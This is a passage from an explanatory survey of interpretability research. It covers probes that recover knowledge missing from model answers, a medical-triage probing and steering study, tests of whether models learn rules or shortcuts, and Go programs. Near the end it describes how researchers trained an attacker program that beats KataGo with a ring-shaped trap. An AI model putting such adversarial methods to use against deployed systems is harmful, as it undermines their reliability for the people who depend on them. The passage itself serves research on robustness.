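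The team tested three external scores. Two use the probability that the model would generate the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third is the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions.

One of their examples asks who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

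| Answer | Probability of generating it | Model's rating when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if the model had not produced it. The probe's $K$ was higher than the best external score for every model and type of question, by a relative average of 40% (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

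On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This limits the practical value of hidden knowledge, because the probe can only choose among answers the model produces. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. With the missing right answers added to the samples, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

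The probe can't have learned who makes the B58 from its training questions, because the team removed overlaps with the test questions. But it may have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones partly by their wording, since the right answers in its training data matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were random samples from the model. Training the same classifier on the text of the questions and answers would show how much the wording contributed. The probe also had 2,000 labelled examples, while the external scores used none.

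*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe on a model's activations to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about both the correct answer and the model's choice.

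### A verdict lost at the last step

A simple linear probe can sometimes recover knowledge that is missing from a model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

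Let $m$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The model answers "yes" when $m > 0$. If $m$ is usually about 4 for valid conclusions and 2 for invalid ones, the model answers "yes" to both, even though $m$ distinguishes them well. In Qwen3-0.6B, $m$ had an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe, but it was above zero for every conclusion.

The remedy is to raise the threshold that $m$ must exceed for a "yes" answer. A threshold fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave almost the same result, mainly by lowering $m$ until it was centred on zero. Letting the model reason first gave 90% accuracy, so reasoning probably added new computation.

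When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the probe and $m$ together to diagnose the failure:

| Probe | $m$ | Diagnosis | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The threshold is wrong | A new threshold or a few examples can help |
| Works | Near chance | The output does not reflect the knowledge | A repair needs access to the activations |
| Near chance | Near chance | No sign of the knowledge | Neither repair can help |

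On a second task, the model had to work out where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid. The probe scored 0.58 and $m$ scored 0.54, leaving little for either repair to recover. As in the Othello studies, a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that a network lacks the information.

A wrong threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. But the best external score in that study came from asking the model to judge an answer, which is similar to reading $m$. A researcher should therefore check whether a model's output probabilities already reveal the knowledge before concluding that it is hidden.

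### Missed hazards in medical messages

In medicine, a gap between knowledge and answers could harm patients. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested recent models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision did not follow it. If the reasoning listed that step among several options, the mention is weak evidence that the model knew it was the right one.

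Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked in two models' activations for knowledge missing from their answers, then tried to close the gap. They gave the models 400 short patient descriptions and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard that required action. Physicians judged that 144 did and 256 did not. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 concepts, flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases, so it barely distinguished the two.

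The researchers then trained linear probes on Qwen's activations, averaged over all input tokens. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted Qwen's 45% detection rate from this and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

They tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

1. In Steerling, they changed the activity of 20 concepts related to the hazard.
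2. They trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen, found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average level in correctly detected cases.
3. At layer 22 of Qwen, they added a direction that runs from the missed hazards to the detected ones:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

4. They did the same at layer 23, where the best probe was, and tried higher strengths.

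| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably turn a model's knowledge into correct answers. The failures are real, but some provide little evidence about steering.

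The Steerling results look much like what we would see if we asked an inconsistent model the same questions twice. Steerling had detected 36% of the hazards in this part of the data. If each answer independently had a 36% chance of being a detection, repeating the questions unchanged would turn 36% of the misses into detections and 64% of the detections into misses. Switching off random concepts changed 31% of the misses and 62% of the detections.

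Basu and colleagues suggest that the SAE intervention failed because information bypassed layer 14 or because later layers compensated. Bypassing seems unlikely because the intervention rebuilt the vectors that layer 14 passes on, which are the later layers' only source. Compensation is possible, but the exact zeros could also mean that the intervention was too weak or never took effect. Setting random features changed nothing either, and rebuilding activations from an SAE normally introduces enough error to change some answers. The SAE was also poor, averaging 1,455 active features per token, compared with 32 in Kendiukhov's cell atlas.

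Adding the direction at layer 23 worked best, with a net gain of 15 hazards. At strength 1, the direction fixed five and broke five, while a random direction fixed seven and broke seven. At strength 5, the direction had a net gain of 10 and a random one had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably does more than disturb the model. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. It also tested the direction on the same cases used to calculate it, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new cases.

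A larger problem is that the reported corrections cover only the hazard cases. A model that told every patient to call an ambulance would correct all 79 misses and keep all 65 detections. Judging the steering also requires the number of new false alarms among the 256 benign cases.

### Testing the 53-point gap

Subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC doesn't give a meaningful gap, because the AUROC measures ranking, while the detection rate depends on a single threshold and doesn't account for false alarms. In Qwen3-0.6B, $m$ ranked conclusions well even though the model's answers were at chance.

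A yes-or-no answer can also have an AUROC, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{share of hazards flagged} + \text{share of benign cases cleared}}{2}$$

For Qwen's answers, this gives (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.65. Accuracy is also a fair basis for comparison. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct for 70%. The gap is large on both measures, but smaller than 53 points.

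Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A response counted as a detection only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor" or "same day". "Contact the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. With a better list, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. For some hazards, such as the 21 that concern privacy, a sensible reply might recommend neither a doctor nor an ambulance. The probe also learned the study's definition of a hazard from labelled cases, while Qwen had only a short prompt.

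The data also contain a shortcut. Half of the cases are descriptions written by a physician, and the other half are real messages about patients in Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes:

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |
| Total | 144 | 256 |

Consider a classifier that recognises only the source and flags every physician-written case. It flags 132 of the 144 hazards and clears 188 of the 256 benign cases, so its AUROC is

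$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) = \frac{0.917 + 0.734}{2} \approx 0.83$$

It would be right on 80% of the cases, more often than Qwen, without any medical knowledge. Basu and colleagues report the models' answers separately for each source, but they give the probe's scores only for all 400 cases together, even in the appendix.

The shortcut can't explain the whole result, however. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.982 puts about 680 of them in the wrong order. The physician-written cases form 132 × 68 = 8,976 of these pairs. Even if all 680 mistakes were among them, the probe's AUROC on those cases would still be about 0.92. The real messages form only 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs, so there it could be as low as 0.70. (These limits are approximate if the 0.982 is an average over several rounds of testing.)

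The probe must therefore distinguish hazards from benign cases among the physician's descriptions, but it may do so mostly from individual words. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer and never fell below 0.954, its score at layer 3. Activations that early, averaged over the whole input, largely reflect which words the input contains. If the physician's hazards mention overdoses and allergic reactions and the benign cases don't, the probe can learn the difference from a few hundred labelled examples. On the logic task, by contrast, the probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and reached 0.95 only by layer 16, so the network had to compute the verdict before the probe could read it.

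The rise from 0.964 to 0.982 in the triage study may reflect something Qwen computed. But the team chose the best of 28 layers using the same cases it scored them on, which inflates the top score a little. Comparison with a classifier trained on word counts, with separate results for each source, would show how much the activations add beyond the words themselves.

### Whose knowledge the probe shows

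The same probe score can be strong or weak evidence about a model, depending on what the probe could have learned from its training data. A probe trained on 2,000 questions about other subjects can't learn from them who makes the Volvo B58. If it gets many such facts right, and text-only baselines don't, the facts must come from the model. But a probe trained on messages labelled by physicians can learn that "overdose" usually means a hazard. In that case, the medical knowledge comes from the labels, and the model supplies only the words in the message.

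Control tasks with random labels don't show whether the real labels follow from easy patterns in the text, so a study also needs examples in which those patterns mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such examples to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points on the three properties tested. For triage, such examples could include a benign message that mentions an overdose many years ago and a message that describes a dangerous combination of two ordinary medicines.

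If the labels coincide completely with the source, no analysis of the same data can separate the two. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Each kind came from a different dataset, and when the researchers removed linear information about the dataset and format, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the dataset's identity also removes anything that coincides with it, so this result does not prove that the model fails to represent kinds of reasoning. A fair test needs several kinds of reasoning in the same format. The triage data are easier to repair, since both sources contain both labels.

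The text of a model's answers can also reveal whether they are correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, a baseline with ten simple features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95 for a 4-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations reached 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

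Behaviour can also provide evidence. If a model gives the right answer after a neutral change to the prompt, such as a request to reason first, it must have had the necessary knowledge or been able to derive it. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more generally in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that look for beliefs and similar states inside language models are too fragile on their own. Behavioural evidence also has limits, since the models in *Inside-Out* failed to produce some answers in 1,000 attempts.

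A probe can be useful even if all its knowledge comes from the physicians' labels rather than the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using one as a separate monitor that sends risky cases to a person instead of trying to correct the model. This would help as long as the monitor worked on real messages and did better than a classifier that reads only the text and takes less compute. The study's real messages included only 12 hazards, of which Qwen detected three, so a new test would need many more hazards.

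## Whether the model has learned the domain's rules or shortcuts

Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers perfectly. It may carry the one, or it may have memorised all 8,100 sums. Both methods give the same answers on two-digit numbers, but only carrying works on three-digit numbers. Similarly, a cell model that has learned which genes rise and fall together, but not which gene controls which, could do well on ordinary cells and fail when an experimenter removes a regulator.

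To test whether a model has learned a rule or a shortcut, researchers need cases where the two lead to different answers. They can create these by changing the inputs, for example by shuffling the pieces at the start of a chess game. They can also keep the inputs and give the model a new task that depends on the same rules.

### A test with random labels

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test models on new tasks, reasoning that how a model generalises from a few examples will show what it has learned. They call their method an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some generalisations over others. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one doesn't read activations.

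The researcher starts with a candidate theory of the domain, which assigns every input to a state. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board, so different inputs can share a state. The test then has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 inputs with these labels.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this 100 times, with new labels and a fresh copy each time.

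Because the labels are random, a copy has no way of working out the label of a board it hasn't seen. But if the model treats two lists of moves as the same board, each copy should give both the same prediction. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state of $x$. The first measure, R-IB, is the tendency to respect states:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

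The second, D-IB, is the tendency to distinguish them:

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) \neq \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Suppose inputs a and b share one state, c and d share another, and a copy predicts 1 for a, b and d and 0 for c. Of the two pairs within a state, a and b get the same prediction but c and d don't, so R-IB is 0.5. Of the four pairs across states, only the two that include c get different predictions, so D-IB is also 0.5.

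Neither measure is enough by itself. A copy that predicts 1 for everything has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, and random guesses would average 0.5 on both. A model with exactly the right theory would have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would average only 0.5, because two different states receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues publish rescaled scores on which 1 is perfect. Even after rescaling, a high D-IB is good evidence only alongside a high R-IB, because random guesses also differ between states.

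### Legal moves without the whole board

They tested five kinds of network in two domains, a lattice and the game Othello. In the lattice domain, an agent steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the state is its position. For Othello, the training data was 20 million games. After training to predict the next move, every network's top choice was legal in all the lattice tests and in at least 99.2% of the Othello tests.

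In Othello, two randomly chosen games that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could appear to recognise the board when it only recognises the set of moves. To keep this shortcut from spoiling the test, the team used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves.

These are the rescaled scores for three of the networks, with untrained copies as a baseline:

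| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The LSTM and Mamba-2 both did better than the transformer on the lattice. They read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary, which suits tracking a position. In Othello, training on millions of games left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

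This is puzzling, because the probing and editing experiments described earlier showed that Othello transformers represent the board and use it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks rely mainly on which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network trained only to predict legal moves gains little from distinguishing them. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the team fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the network often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one.

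Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to answer real questions about the board, such as whether it holds more black or white discs. The transformer was right 96% of the time if it had first trained on games and 75% if it had not. Training on games had evidently taught it something useful about the board that its R-IB and D-IB did not reflect. The team reports that networks with better probe scores also did better on these questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but it compared only a handful of networks. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't readily generalise by the candidate theory from 100 examples, but the model may still have the information.

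### Orbits without a law of gravity

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force $F$ between a planet and its sun depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, the distance $r$ between them, and a constant $G$. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

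They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. When they first gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance.

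As a control, the experiment used a simple method that was given each planet's true state and copied the forces from the two most similar known cases. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The examples were therefore sufficient for a learner that starts with the right variables.

The transformer clearly did not use Newton's law to generalise. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but this is harder to establish. Even if its predictions were merely inaccurate, symbolic regression would produce a different formula for each sample, because it would be fitting errors that vary between samples.

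In a smaller test, the team gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so the models failed to recognise that it applied.

### Training for Kepler or for Newton

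In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the transformer's failure to how it had been set up.

The first cause was the format of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so two neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as two distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors and got an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network with such a blurred map can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces. In experiments on simple waves, they found that the error of the map followed

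$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, D^{-1.15} \, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids that problem, but small errors build up because the network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. Eventually the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

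The network still fitted ellipses instead of computing forces. The last change was to limit how many past positions it could see. Under Newton's laws two are enough. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_i - \vec{r}_{i-1} + \vec{a}_i \, \Delta t^2$$

where $\vec{r}_i$ is the current position and $\vec{a}_i$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. Two positions don't determine an ellipse by themselves, so a network that sees only two has a strong incentive to compute the acceleration. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve. Linear probes found what this reasoning predicts:

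| Positions the network can see | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also predicted distant positions more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by prediction error would therefore pick this network, which fits ellipses. Ellipses correctly describe one planet orbiting one sun, but they fail when a passing star disturbs the orbit.

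The experiment tested only part of Newton's law. Every simulated sun pulled equally hard, so the network never had to learn the role of mass. The evidence that the network is Newtonian comes from probes, not from the fine-tuning test that the original transformer failed. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the forces would cope with radically unfamiliar cases.

### Chess with shuffled starting positions

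Chess960 is a variant of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements. The pieces move as usual and the principles of good play still apply, but memorised openings are useless, so it is a convenient test of whether a chess network has learned principles or familiar patterns.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six strategic concepts on a standard collection of chess positions, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, which strong players had labelled. The accuracies for two of their three types of probe were:

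| Concept | Sparse vector, standard | Sparse vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83% | 77% | 77% | 73% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 85% | 76% | 77% | 70% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% | 71% | 69% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% | 80% | 68% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% | 73% | 63% |
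| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% | 82% | 73% |

A knight outpost is an advanced square where enemy pawns can't drive the knight away. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as 10–20%, but their figures show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. With so few positions per concept, any single figure could easily be off by several points. But accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so the drop is probably real.

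They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, the probes may explain part of the drop in scores, because they were trained only on standard positions. The network could represent outposts in Chess960 along a slightly different direction, which a probe trained on Chess960 positions would find. The team did train such probes, but they had only 40 positions per concept, which is very few for training a probe, and many of the scores were even lower. The two sets of positions also came from different sources, so part of the drop may reflect how people chose and labelled them. Testing the probes on new standard positions labelled by the same players would show how large that part is.

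Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues call the later layers "alien". AlphaZero's network showed a similar pattern for some concepts, but its later layers may no longer have used those concepts.

As for play, Lomasov and colleagues state that the network drops from a rating of 2750 to nearly amateur level in Chess960, but they report no games of their own. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size by a similar method and tested its play directly. Their network is much weaker, so the results don't carry over exactly. They removed every position from the training data that can arise only when a pawn is promoted, such as one with three white queens, so that other positions of this kind would be unfamiliar to the network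 in the tests. They measured how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched the first choice of Stockfish, the conventional chess engine:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces from promotion | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

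The 22.7% understates how well the network plays, because there are many good first moves and the network may pick a different one from Stockfish. On the boards crowded with knights, though, its moves were still mostly legal but showed no strategy.

In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network's few illegal moves all involved moving a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 positions with a pin, so it handled pins almost perfectly but not as a strict rule.

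In full games of Chess960, 99.4% of the network's moves were legal, but it played less well than in standard chess. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Judging by the tournament ratings, its expected score against level-2 Stockfish fell from about two-thirds to one-third. A full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network's weaker play continued beyond the opening.

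On Lichess, where the model played people and other programs, its rating was about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish calculates the same way from any position. A model's rating against people can therefore stay level even when it plays worse, because its opponents play worse too.

The network seems to have learned how pieces move in a way that carries over to unfamiliar boards, but part of its strategy depends on the patterns of standard chess. So a researcher who asks whether a model "knows the rules" should test the parts of the domain separately.

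### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Researchers can infer what a network has learned by studying its behaviour or using probes, but they can also try to work out the calculation itself. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) for language models that solve simple arithmetic problems. They found that individual neurons acted as narrow heuristics, each favouring answers in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. They found no general method, such as carrying digits, and no memorised table.

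An invented example shows how this can produce exact answers. For 47 + 38, one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 80 to 89, and another raises the scores of all answers that end in 5. Only 85 gets a boost from both. No neuron adds the numbers, but with enough overlapping heuristics, the right answer usually gets the highest score.

A collection of heuristics is hard to tell apart from a general method on familiar problems, because each heuristic is correct for the cases it covers. Errors appear where a heuristic is missing. For example, if no neuron responds to answers between 340 and 349, the model may get the last digit of such an answer right but its size wrong. The gaps would then be scattered over particular combinations of range and digits, rather than matching a topic such as "addition".

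Vafa and colleagues cite a similar analysis of an Othello network from the same year, which also found a bag of heuristics. This fits their own finding that a network can identify the legal moves without correctly reconstructing the whole board.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who understand a network's calculation should be able to predict what it will do on new inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe detecting failures on such inputs as a significant challenge for current interpretability. They suggest checking which changes to an input leave the model's internal calculation the same, since a model that is unaffected by irrelevant changes tends to perform better on new data.

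Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested the idea with 270 small transformers. Each network read a string of up to 40 brackets and classified it as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

- **Counting:** the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** in addition, at no point do the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones.

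The string "(())" satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and "())" satisfies neither. Every training example satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The unfamiliar test strings were like "())(", which satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

Most networks followed one of the two rules fairly consistently, but a few one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because it would have failed on half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up this shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar data. A shortcut can therefore remain in a network without affecting its results on any ordinary test.

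The team looked at each network's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. In some networks, an attention component distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a component usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. The same approach worked for 79 language models that had learned to turn English statements into questions, again from examples that fitted two rules.

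The team then made every attention component in the bracket networks draw equally on all earlier positions. If the telltale pattern implemented the nesting rule, removing it should have made the networks follow the rule less closely. This happened for one type of component, but for the other, much more common type, the networks followed the rule more closely without the pattern. The pattern was a reliable sign of the rule even where it worked against the rule. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where red hair can accompany a different response to painkillers without causing it.

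The intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across networks, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. This matters for all the interventions described so far, because a model may still depend on a component in rare cases even if disabling it changes nothing on ordinary inputs.

Other evidence favours causal methods. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, in which internal features that affect a model's output predicted its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that don't. Li and colleagues' own method also needs conditions that rarely hold outside the laboratory. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of networks to learn which attention patterns go with which rule. Researchers can't do that with a large language model,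 or for a shortcut they haven't thought of.

### A trap that beats superhuman Go programs

Researchers found the best-known shortcut in a superhuman program without any theory of what the program had learned. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures an opposing group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

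For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to a position but had no access to the network's parameters. The *Adversarial policies in Go* website describes the trap the attacker discovered. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't react to the danger until it is too late.

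The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. One of the researchers learned to set the trap without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it. A later version of the paper compares KataGo's activations on ring-shaped and ordinary groups, but by then the researchers knew from the attack which groups to examine.

More training seems the obvious remedy for a known gap. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its practice games from positions that expose the gap, and the program now defends well against the original attacker. To test whether this and two other defences had closed the gap, Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against each improved program (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The amount of search is measured in visits, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

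| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

The two results for the nine rounds come from different attackers. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, so extra search helps against some attacks. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, but ring attacks beat the transformer too, so the network's design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program never meets an opponent with different blind spots.

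Nearly all the reliable attacks used a ring, but its size, its position and the stones inside it varied. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the programs' defence against one version often failed against the next. This would be expected if the programs had learned a list of dangerous patterns rather than the general rule about surrounded groups. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent ring-shaped groups. Lost games alone can't establish this, since a program could represent the ring and still misjudge whether it is safe.

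The May 2024 network is the newest with a published result against the trap. KataGo has continued to train since then, so how vulnerable it is today is uncertain. People can also beat it in other ways. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reported that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, playing with a two-stone head start, lost the first game to KataGo and then won two. The match was not a test of the ring trap.

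Searching for losses works well in Go because the rules determine who has won, so an attacker can play millions of games without anyone labelling them. A similar search in medicine would need some other way to recognise a wrong diagnosis. The search finds only failures, and researchers still have to work out what the losing positions have in common. Methods that read activations could help with this, since researchers can use the lost games to choose which concept to probe for.

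## Recovering knowledge that people do not have

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so some of its skill may rest on ideas that nobody has named. McGrath and colleagues read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, and Lomasov and colleagues found that such concepts become harder to read in the later layers of another chess network. These probe results don't settle the question, because a low score for human concepts doesn't show that the network has other concepts in their place.

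Because nobody can label examples of an unnamed concept, researchers have to confirm it in other ways, such as testing whether it is useful. They can check whether players who study the concept find better moves, or whether a medical measurement based on it works on new patients.

### Solving for an unnamed chess concept

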